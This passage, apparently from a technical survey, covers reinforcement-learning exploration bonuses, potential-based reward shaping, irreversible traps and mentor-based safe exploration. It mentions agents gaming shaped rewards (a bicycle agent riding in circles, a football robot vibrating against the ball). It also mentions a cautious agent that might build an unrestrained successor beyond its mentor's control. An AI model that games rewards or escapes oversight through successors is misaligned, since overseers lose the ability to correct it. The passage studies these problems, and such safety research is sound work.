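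The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge. Pseudo-counts, the oldest of them, reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer methods, while ε-greedy exploration did poorly. On five of six other games with a reputation for hard exploration, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. On the games where exploration was easy, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, and the two prediction-error bonuses only matched ε-greedy.

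Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, as was common, so they used a weight suited to a game with almost no rewards in games with many. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of what a designer gets by moving a bonus to a new task without retuning it. Their version of random network distillation also left out some of the techniques behind its best published scores. The benchmark compares scores and does not show how the agents' behavior differed.

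### Turning the bonus down

The simplest remedy is to shrink the bonus on a schedule, regardless of what the agent has seen. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (Behboudian et al., 2022) multiplies the bonus by a number that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount at each update until it reaches 0. From then on, even in the endless building, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the best policy for its training reward is the best policy for the task.

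The schedule has to leave enough time with the bonus for the agent to find the task reward, and enough time without it to unlearn needless exploration. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested a schedule that reduced the bonus to zero halfway through training, using random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. It probably did well early because the usual weight on the bonus was too high and the schedule passed through better values as it decreased. The later collapse suggests that the game's rare rewards could not sustain the agent's behaviour without the bonus.

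### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add reward permanently without changing the best policy. They were concerned more with hand-designed rewards for apparent progress than with novelty, because agents had found ways to collect such rewards without progressing. A program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal, and it collected the reward repeatedly by riding in small circles. When a robot footballer was rewarded for touching the ball, it stayed beside the ball and vibrated so that it touched it as often as possible.

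Their solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The rewards from successive steps then cancel. Writing s₀, s₁, s₂ for the states that the agent passes through, the discounted sum begins

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

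γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving a total extra reward of −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the tidying robot, carrying a cup, has a potential of 1 in the hall, 2 at the kitchen door and 4 at the dishwasher. Once it has put the cup in, the episode ends and the potential is 0. The three steps give bonuses of 0.8, 1.6 and −4. Discounted, they add up to 0.8 + 1.44 − 3.24 = −1, which is minus the potential of the hall. If the robot goes back to the hall from the kitchen door and starts again, the loop adds −0.19 and the rest of the trip, discounted to the original start, adds −0.81, so the total is still −1 and the robot gains nothing by circling.

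The final potential has to be zero, or at least the same for every way of ending the episode. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on how the episode ends, and the agent can earn extra reward by choosing a particular ending. Marek Grześ pointed this out in 2017. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a designer who lets a network learn the potentials must impose this condition explicitly, because training does not guarantee it.

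Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward based on single transitions is safe in every environment, though other forms can be safe in particular ones. Eric Wiewiora later showed that for simple table-based learners, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting each state's value estimate at Φ(s), a first guess that experience then corrects.

A potential can also remove the incentive to wander. Let Φ be b times the number of tiles that the robot has seen so far in the episode. A new tile raises the potential by b, but the robot also pays 1 per cent of the potential it already has. With a discount rate of 0.99, the extra reward for a new tile after k earlier ones is

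b × (0.99 − 0.01k).

The first new tile earns the robot almost the full bonus, the hundredth earns nothing, and later ones reduce its reward. Over an endless walk, these amounts add up to zero. They also add up to zero if the robot stops at the goal, because the potential drops to zero there and the robot loses all the bonus it has collected. The two plans differ only in the task reward of 1, so the robot goes to the goal.

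Most novelty bonuses in use do not have this form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tests two of them, E3B and NovelD, and notes that neither comes from a potential, so both may change the best policy. Their novelty counts also reset every episode, so the bonuses don't fade over training as a bonus based on lifelong counts does. A few newer bonuses are designed to have the safe form. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) derives a potential from a learned measure of distance between states and proves invariance with the same telescoping argument.

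### Paying the bonus back

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) noticed that an existing bonus needs almost no conversion before a designer can use it safely. Let F_t be the bonus at step t, and U_t the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is already a difference of potentials with Φ = −U. The agent does not need to know U in advance, because it only receives F.

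The problem arises at the end of the episode, where the telescoping sum leaves U₀, the discounted total of all the bonuses, which the agent's actions can change. The method gives the bonus as usual until the last step, then subtracts the whole discounted total. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.99 and bonuses of 0.5 on each of the first two steps, the agent loses about 1.015 on the third. Discounted to the start of the episode, that loss is 0.995, which cancels the bonuses.

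The proof assumes only that a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. At any step, future bonuses cancel out because each is later subtracted. This leaves only the subtraction of bonuses already received, which the current action cannot change. Prediction-error and count-based bonuses meet the assumption, but empowerment generally does not, because it rates a state by what the agent could do next.

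An agent that fully understood this arrangement would have no reason to seek novelty. The method helps only while the agent has not yet connected the early bonus with the later repayment, and its inventors say the delay is there to make this connection hard to learn. The exploration therefore depends on a temporary mistake that training should eventually correct.

Timing therefore matters, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) makes it adjustable. In its more general method, called generalized reward matching, a penalty cancels each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0, the penalty is immediate, so there is no net bonus. With a very large D, all the penalties come at the end. The paper proves that such schemes, if they may also split a penalty over several steps, include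 every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

They tested the corrections on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was α/n, where n counts visits to a position within the current episode. This bonus can make the agent linger on a tile it has just entered, because waiting one step earns α/2, waiting a second step earns α/3, and so on. Each step of delay also loses up to 1 − γ of the goal reward. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the first wait adds 0.0025 and loses up to 0.01, so the agent should move on. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the first two waits add 0.01 and 0.0067 and lose up to 0.005 each, so an agent maximising the training reward would waste at least two steps on every new tile.

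The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Fewer is better, and the maximum is 640. For the corrected versions, it shows results for the variant that also subtracts the average bonus.

| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 (never learned the task) |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 |
| Repayment at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 |
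| Repayment after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Repayment after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 |

The plain bonus did little harm where the calculation predicts no dawdling, and lengthened the route by about two thirds where it predicts some. In the same column, the agent without a bonus never learned the task, so the bonus was necessary despite the harm. The ten-step repayment kept the benefit and removed nearly all of the harm. Subtracting the average bonus mattered for some of the other versions. Without it, the agent that repaid at the end failed completely at α = 0.02. A large penalty on the last step at first teaches an agent that ending an episode is bad, and in DoorKey reaching the goal ends the episode.

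In a second test, the agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away, a task easy enough to need no bonus. The agent found the best route after about 500 episodes without a bonus, but took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards with a random network distillation bonus. The corrected versions that subtracted the average bonus learned about as fast as the agent with no bonus.

Forbes and colleagues (2025) report a different result in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent that had all its bonuses subtracted at the end of the episode never scored a point. The subtracted amount has to grow to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 from the first step becomes a penalty of about 23,000 a thousand steps later, which severely disrupts learning. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked best among the delays they tried, but that agent still scored significantly less than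 one with the uncorrected bonus.

Their alternative changes the bonus only where the bonus would change a decision. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future task reward and its future bonuses. If an action looks worse for the task than the current policy, the method lowers the bonus until the action is also worse in total. If an action looks at least as good for the task, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that the total is at least as good too. The agent can keep collecting novelty bonuses indefinitely, as long as it loses no task reward by doing so. A version that phased in these changes during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus, with 20 runs of each, and every version beat the earlier corrections.

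This guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. Early in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has seen almost no task reward, so it can't judge which actions are worse for the task, and the method has little information to work with when exploration matters most. This is presumably why phasing the method in helped.

### Two policies and a constraint

Another way to protect the final policy is to train two policies: an exploration policy that receives the bonus, and a task policy that learns from the same experience using only the task reward. The designer deploys the task policy. The bonus then cannot bias the deployed policy directly, but it still affects what data that policy learns from. If the exploration policy never reaches the goal, the task policy gets no examples of reaching it. The task policy must also learn from actions it would not have chosen, which many popular algorithms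 do badly. Separate value estimates for the bonus and the task reward are not enough if a single policy acts on their sum. Burda and colleagues' agents were trained this way and still played beside deadly objects.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, combined two policies with a rule for tuning the bonus. Their aim is to

maximise task return + bonus return, subject to task return = the best possible task return.

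Nobody knows the best possible task return during training, so a policy trained on the task reward alone serves as a stand-in. The exploring policy maximises (1 + α) × task reward + bonus, where α is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts. When the exploring policy earns less task reward than the stand-in, α rises and the task counts for more. When it earns more, α falls and the bonus counts for more. The two policies take turns at collecting data, switching when their shared objective stops improving. (Designers can use the same kind of multiplier to keep expected harm below a limit.)

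In the endless building with b = 0.02, the stand-in reaches the goal and the exploring policy walks past it, so α rises. Once α exceeds 0.98, the goal is worth more than the 1.98 in bonuses beyond it, and the exploring policy stops there too.

Chen and colleagues built a small maze to show the effect. The goal was at the top, and objects in a corridor at the bottom changed position at the start of each episode, so they always looked new. An agent with a fixed bonus did worse than one without a bonus, because the corridor distracted it. The agent with the adjustable multiplier did best. Its multiplier, α, fell for the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps as the agent began to exploit what it had found.

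They then ran 61 Atari games with random network distillation as the bonus, and estimated how likely a run of each method was to outscore a run without any bonus:

| Method | Probability of beating no bonus |
|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 0.49 |
| Fixed bonus, rescaled task reward | 0.54 |
| Bonus that fades on a schedule | 0.57 |
| Two policies kept similar, no constraint | 0.51 |
| Two policies with the constraint | 0.65 |

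The first row matches the 2019 benchmark. Across many games, adding a fixed bonus was no more likely to raise the score than to lower it. All the methods below that row used the rescaled task reward, so the second row is the right comparison for them. Using two policies without the constraint did slightly worse than the second row, which suggests that the improvement came from the constraint. Fading the bonus helped on average here, although it collapsed on Montezuma's Revenge. However, one schedule can't suit every game. In most games α rose during training, while in Carnival it fell towards the end and the score jumped. In a smaller set of games, no fixed weight on the bonus did consistently well, even when the researchers searched for the best weight in each game.

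The method offers no proof that the best policies stay the best, because its constraint uses the task-only policy as a stand-in for an optimal one. If the task-only policy has learned only to pick up socks in the hall, the exploring policy satisfies the constraint by collecting as many socks, and may spend the rest of its time on novelty. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with prediction error on inverse-model features.

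### What the proofs leave open

A policy-invariant bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but the proof does not show that training will find one of them or how long it will take. Subtracting each bonus immediately after giving it satisfies the theorem but does not help the agent. If training stops early or gets stuck, the agent's policy may be optimal for neither the task reward nor the training reward, and the theorem does not apply to such a policy.

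Bahrpeyma lists several ways in which practice departs from the theory. Adding a constant to every potential should not change the ranking of policies, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well neural-network agents learned. Many agents store old experience and learn from it again later. If the designer recomputes the next state's potential with the latest network but keeps the old value for the current state, the terms no longer cancel. If a potential depends on the agent's own changing networks, the guarantee applies to a larger system that includes the learner rather than to the original task.

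Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, studied how trained agents behave on five maps from MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. They tested three bonuses: a count-based bonus, an entropy bonus for keeping action choices random, and prediction error on inverse-model features. On each map, they trained agents ten times with no bonus, ten times with each bonus alone, and ten times with each bonus subtracted again after a delay.

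To compare behaviour, they ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts and counted how often each agent stood on each tile. The divergence between two agents is the sum of the absolute differences in these counts, divided by 5,000. It is 0 if both agents spend the same share of time on every tile and 2 if they never use the same tile. Half the divergence is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend on different tiles to match the other. The table gives the divergence from the agent with no bonus, first for the plain bonus and then for the corrected one. It omits the largest map, where most agents never learned the task.

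| Bonus | DoorKey 8×8 | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

Agents with plain bonuses spent about 14 to 50 per cent of their time on different tiles from the agent with no bonus. The correction, which provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged, brought the agents closer to the no-bonus agent in only 5 of 12 comparisons. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only optimal policies, because neither the corrected agents nor the agents they were compared with had necessarily reached one.

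The no-bonus agent is a poor standard for good behaviour. It failed to learn the task in two of ten runs on each of the smaller DoorKey map and the map with red and blue doors, and in every run on the largest map. Only the count-based agents learned the task on the largest map, in four runs with the plain bonus and six with the corrected one. In the empty room, the no-bonus agent often took the efficient route but sometimes made unnecessary turns. The agent with the plain entropy bonus diverged from the no-bonus agent by 0.77 and took an almost perfect route, so a high divergence can mean that the bonus improved the policy.

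The measure also picks up differences unrelated to what the bonus rewards. The largest divergence, 0.99, came from an entropy bonus with a weight of one millionth. At that weight the bonus is less than 0.000002 per step, thousands of times below the threshold in the wandering example, so it could hardly have made a different policy optimal. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not list the divergence between separate sets of agents trained without a bonus, which would show how much of the variation comes from chance.

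The clearest sign of distraction came from the four-rooms map, where the goal and the starting point changed from episode to episode. Every agent with a bonus earned less reward on average than the agent without one, except the agent with the corrected entropy bonus. Agents with the uncorrected entropy or prediction-error bonus lingered in rooms they had already explored and seldom found the goal. The correction brought both closer to the no-bonus agent, but it moved the agent with the count-based bonus further away. In the layout that the researchers examined, the agent with the corrected count-based bonus explored three of the rooms but hardly visited the area around the goal.

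## Why guaranteed learning is dangerous where mistakes cannot be undone

A policy-invariant bonus does not change the policy an agent ends up with, but the agent still has to survive long enough to learn that policy. Most proofs that an agent will learn to act well assume that it can recover from any mistake. If some mistakes are permanent, a strong enough guarantee of learning forces the agent to make them.

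### The assumption that nothing is permanent

The tidying robot can drive back out of the wrong room, but if it drives down the stairs and breaks its wheels, it can't get back up. An environment is ergodic if, with a suitable policy, the agent can get from any state to any other, so a flat with stairs is not ergodic for this robot. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that algorithms that explore simply by favouring rarely visited states rely on ergodicity, and that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much. A count-based bonus rewards the robot as much for reaching the bottom of the stairs as for reaching any other place it has never been.

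A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent can enter but never leave. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example with two actions, such as pressing button A or button B. In one world, button A earns a reward of 1 each time, while button B takes the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. In another world, the buttons are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, whichever button it presses first is wrong in one of them. An agent that presses the wrong button first loses almost 1,000 points over 1,000 steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It has no solution unless the agent gets information from somewhere other than its own trials.

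Researchers measure such losses as regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned from the start minus the reward the agent earned. Standard proofs show that regret per step shrinks towards zero. According to Kosoy, some of these proofs avoid the trap problem by assuming that there are no traps. Others divide the agent's life into episodes, and either return the agent to the start after each episode or measure regret only from the agent's state when each episode begins. With the latter method, an agent can fall into a trap in episode three and still have zero regret in episode four, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

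Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. If one of two buttons leads to a trap, an agent using ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.01 has a 0.5 per cent chance of pressing it at random on each step. The probability that the agent avoids the trap for 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. This risk is unacceptable for a spacecraft or surgical robot that cannot be trained in a realistic enough simulation.

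### Doing as well as possible from here

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a more forgiving standard in 2011. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any policy could from the agent's current position:

V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Here hₜ is everything that has happened before step t. V^π(hₜ) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from step t onward under its policy π, and V\*(hₜ) is what it could expect under the best possible policy. Both are scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of what happens next. This class is very broad and includes environments with traps and environments whose rules change over time or depend on the whole past.

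Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap vanish. Suppose one lever pays out two times in three and another one time in three. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must pull the better lever with a probability that tends to 1. A weakly optimal agent can keep making occasional lapses forever, as long as the share of its pulls on the better lever tends to 1.

Both values in the formula count only rewards from the agent's present position onward. Aslanides (2017) notes in *AIXIjs* that every policy is therefore asymptotically optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap, because all policies do equally well there. Since past losses don't count, asymptotic optimality ought to be much easier to achieve safely than low regret.

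### Curiosity and the cat

Guaranteed learning isn't safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about any event E whose occurrence can be determined from an agent's full history, such as the agent's destruction. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true world meets one condition, then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

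An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation recurs for ever in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability, however small. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible. So the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare it to a mental hospital, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm.

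E can be any event, so the theorem also covers harm that leaves the agent intact. If the tidying robot is asymptotically optimal and always has some way of setting fire to the flat, it will eventually do so.

The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the "try everything" lemma. Suppose the robot keeps passing a boiler with a button on it. It has pressed the button 20 times without benefit, and it never presses it again. A second world could match the real one until the 21st press, after which the robot receives the maximum reward at every step for ever. The robot never makes that press, so it cannot tell the two worlds apart.

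In the imagined world, the best policy is worth 1 each time the robot passes the boiler, because the robot could press the button. The robot's actual policy is worth less, say 0.9. This gap of 0.1 returns at every visit and never shrinks to zero, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal there. But the guarantee covers every computable world, including this one. The robot must therefore press the button again, and the same argument applies after any number of presses.

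The lemma extends to plans of several steps by induction. If the agent carries out the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from an imagined world of permanent maximum reward, so it must sometimes take the fifth step too.

The theorem follows quickly. If each press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blowing up the boiler, the boiler has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 presses and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Its chance of survival tends to zero as the presses continue.

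The gap between 0.9 and 1 depends on the theorem's one condition, the No Heaven Assumption, under which no course of action in the true world has a value that approaches 1. Such a value would mean near-maximal reward for nearly all of the future that the agent takes into account. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it keeps receiving lesser rewards between those times. If the true world offered such a heaven, the agent could settle there and stop exploring, since nothing could be better.

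The known agents with this guarantee try everything even without the assumption, because of how they explore. One repeatedly draws a possible world at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to gain information. Their exploration declines as they learn, but a weakly or strongly optimal agent's exploration cannot decline so quickly that any recurring plan goes untried.

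### A good learner that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible world and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. It can explore at first and then rationally stop. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button always giving 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to the rewards starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount rate is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

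If the agent tries the uncertain button once, at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding that the button pays 1, and it can then go on pressing it. Otherwise it earns nothing on that step and returns to the button that pays 0.5, which gives a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose that the agent presses the uncertain button at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100. The starting steps after 100 had a total probability of only 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the chance that the button will ever pay is now 1 in 103. Even if a button that ever pays were certain to pay straight away, another try would be worth at most

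(1/103) × 1 + (102/103) × 0.45 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent should stop. Waiting makes no difference, because the agent learns nothing about the button without pressing it. If the button starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will never find out.

A failed try here loses the agent only one step's reward, so exploring is worthwhile whenever the chance of immediate success is above about 9 per cent. If a failed try led to a trap with no reward, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent, and the agent would not have pressed the button even at step 0.

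AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable world, may also stop exploring, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable given their theorem. However, stopping does not guarantee safety. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's initial beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

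### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns an infinite future, so an asymptotically optimal robot might leave the boiler alone for a thousand years and still meet the definition. The theorem also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable world. An engineer would not take seriously a world that turns into paradise on the 21st press of a boiler button, and if the designer can build that judgement into the agent, the proof no longer holds. Researchers have identified only a few agents with the guarantee, all of them idealised. The theorem does not imply that a neural network trained with a novelty bonus will destroy itself.

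Cohen and colleagues defend the generality of their setting. They argue that if the result held only for small environments with a fixed list of states, one might expect the difficulty to disappear as AI improves, as crashes by self-driving cars might. Their result suggests that it won't. But Kosoy's two-button example is better evidence that the problem matters in practice, because it needs only two possible worlds and a finite number of steps, although it rules out a stricter standard, low regret from the start. It also shows that prior knowledge helps only if it bears on where the traps are. An agent that has narrowed the possibilities to two worlds still can't tell which actions are safe if the traps are in different places in each.

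An agent that gives up guaranteed learning to avoid irreversible mistakes has to accept that some of the ideas it refuses to test might be right. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would enable him to fly. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, that the agent will do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs, but sometimes it hands control to the mentor and learns from what happens.

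The probability of a handover depends on how much the agent expects to learn. For a handover of m steps, the agent estimates the information gain G about the world and the mentor's policy. It then computes

min(1, η × G / m),

where η is a constant that the designer sets. The handover probability is a weighted average of this number over all lengths, with weights of 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two steps, 1/12 for three and so on. The full formula also includes the gains that the agent expected a few steps earlier, so that a handover has a good chance of lasting long enough to be useful.

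Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of a handover tends to zero, and that in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If the handover probability kept rising above some fixed level, the agent would gain infinite information, which is impossible. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch if its own policy earned less. The proof requires that the agent's initial beliefs include both the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent does not look further and further ahead as time goes on.

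They tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 on every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than the mentor, and handed over control on only 6.7 per cent of steps. But the other three agents had no mentor to help them avoid the traps, so the result supports having a mentor more than it supports this particular rule for when to call on one.

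The mentor need not be an expert, but its behaviour must be safe. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions, because that interferes less with the agent, provided the supervisor can be trusted to recognise them. In a complex environment, people may avoid danger only because the dangerous sequences of actions are too complicated to stumble on, and they might not recognise such a sequence if the agent began one.

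Mentee's guarantee has a large gap because only its exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can generalise badly and enter a trap that it mistakes for a good opportunity.

### Making the agent wary of novelty

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this gap with an agent that plans for the worst. The agent ranks possible worlds by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those worlds. It defers to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, or when the worst-case reward is zero.

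This agent also matches its mentor in the limit and asks for help less and less often. For any event in a class that the designer fixes in advance, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it, even if the designer never describes that particular event. But the mentor might cause the event, and the guarantee then no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

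Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect more simply. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. Suppose that it gives probability p to a future in which it receives −L for ever. Its predicted value is then at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the predicted value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once the probability of disaster, p, reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance is enough. An agent that considers every computable world can never rule out that something unprecedented will cause disaster, so novelty lowers its predicted value, which is the opposite of what a novelty bonus does.

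To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands control to one at random. When it is not already following a mentor, it does this at step t with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's shortfall against its best mentor, squared and summed over T steps, grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall approaches zero. They also proved that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a fixed constant.

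Each extra bit of description therefore doubles the L that the designer needs, and the bound on the shortfall grows with the square of L. With L = 999, one term of that bound is 6,000,000 × T^(2/3). The shortfall summed over T steps can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T passes about 2 × 10²⁰. The agent might do far better than its bound, but it is not computable, so nobody can run it to find out.

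Ebtekar and Cohen point to other limits. Because the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, it also avoids beneficial outcomes that no mentor could achieve. It might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### How often the agent has to ask

Kosoy had already shown in 2019 that an advisor can be enough if it never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The bound on average regret then shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so changing the discount rate γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 cuts the bound to a tenth, all else equal. The result covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

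A real robot hardly ever sees the same state twice, so it has to judge whether advice from one situation applies in another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that advice carries over to similar situations, with a risk that grows as the situations become less similar. They first prove that, despite this assumption, any agent whose share of steps spent asking for help shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would.

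Their proof divides situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and that the wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks for advice 1,000 times gets no advice about at least 9,000 of the sections. If it guesses wrongly in half of those, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

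The problem becomes easier if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent can then follow its best prediction of what the mentor would do, and ask for help whenever the current situation is too different from every situation in which it knows the mentor took the predicted action. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's tends to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

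In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. They compared the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven scores badly even if it then does as well as anyone could in Hell.

The drawback is the number of questions the agent must ask, which over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) if it takes n numbers to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent running for a million steps would ask on about 3 per cent of them when n = 1 and about 53 per cent when n = 10. A camera image takes thousands of numbers to describe. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem.

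### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from them. The agent learns nothing when it abstains.

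They proved that caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. They also proved that caution can't always succeed. Suppose an agent will meet 1,000 situations, all so unfamiliar that committing could either earn 1 point each time or lose 999 points at once. If the agent always abstains, it may forgo 1,000 points, but if it commits even once to find out, it may lose 999.

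Between these extremes, their algorithm commits only within a certain distance of what is familiar, and permanently abstains wherever evidence within that distance shows that committing does harm. This is less strict than requiring evidence of safety before the agent acts at all. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret tends to zero. The trusted distance grows with the planned number of steps, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a bad loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their guarantee therefore doesn't extend to true traps, where the agent can't make up for the loss however long the run.

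## Limits on expected harm during exploration

Much of the harm an exploring agent does leaves it able to carry on, so it is not a trap. A robot may dent a door frame or break a cup, for example, and its owner may accept a few breakages while it learns. The designer can then let the agent explore within a limit on harm instead of forbidding harm entirely.

### A budget for harm

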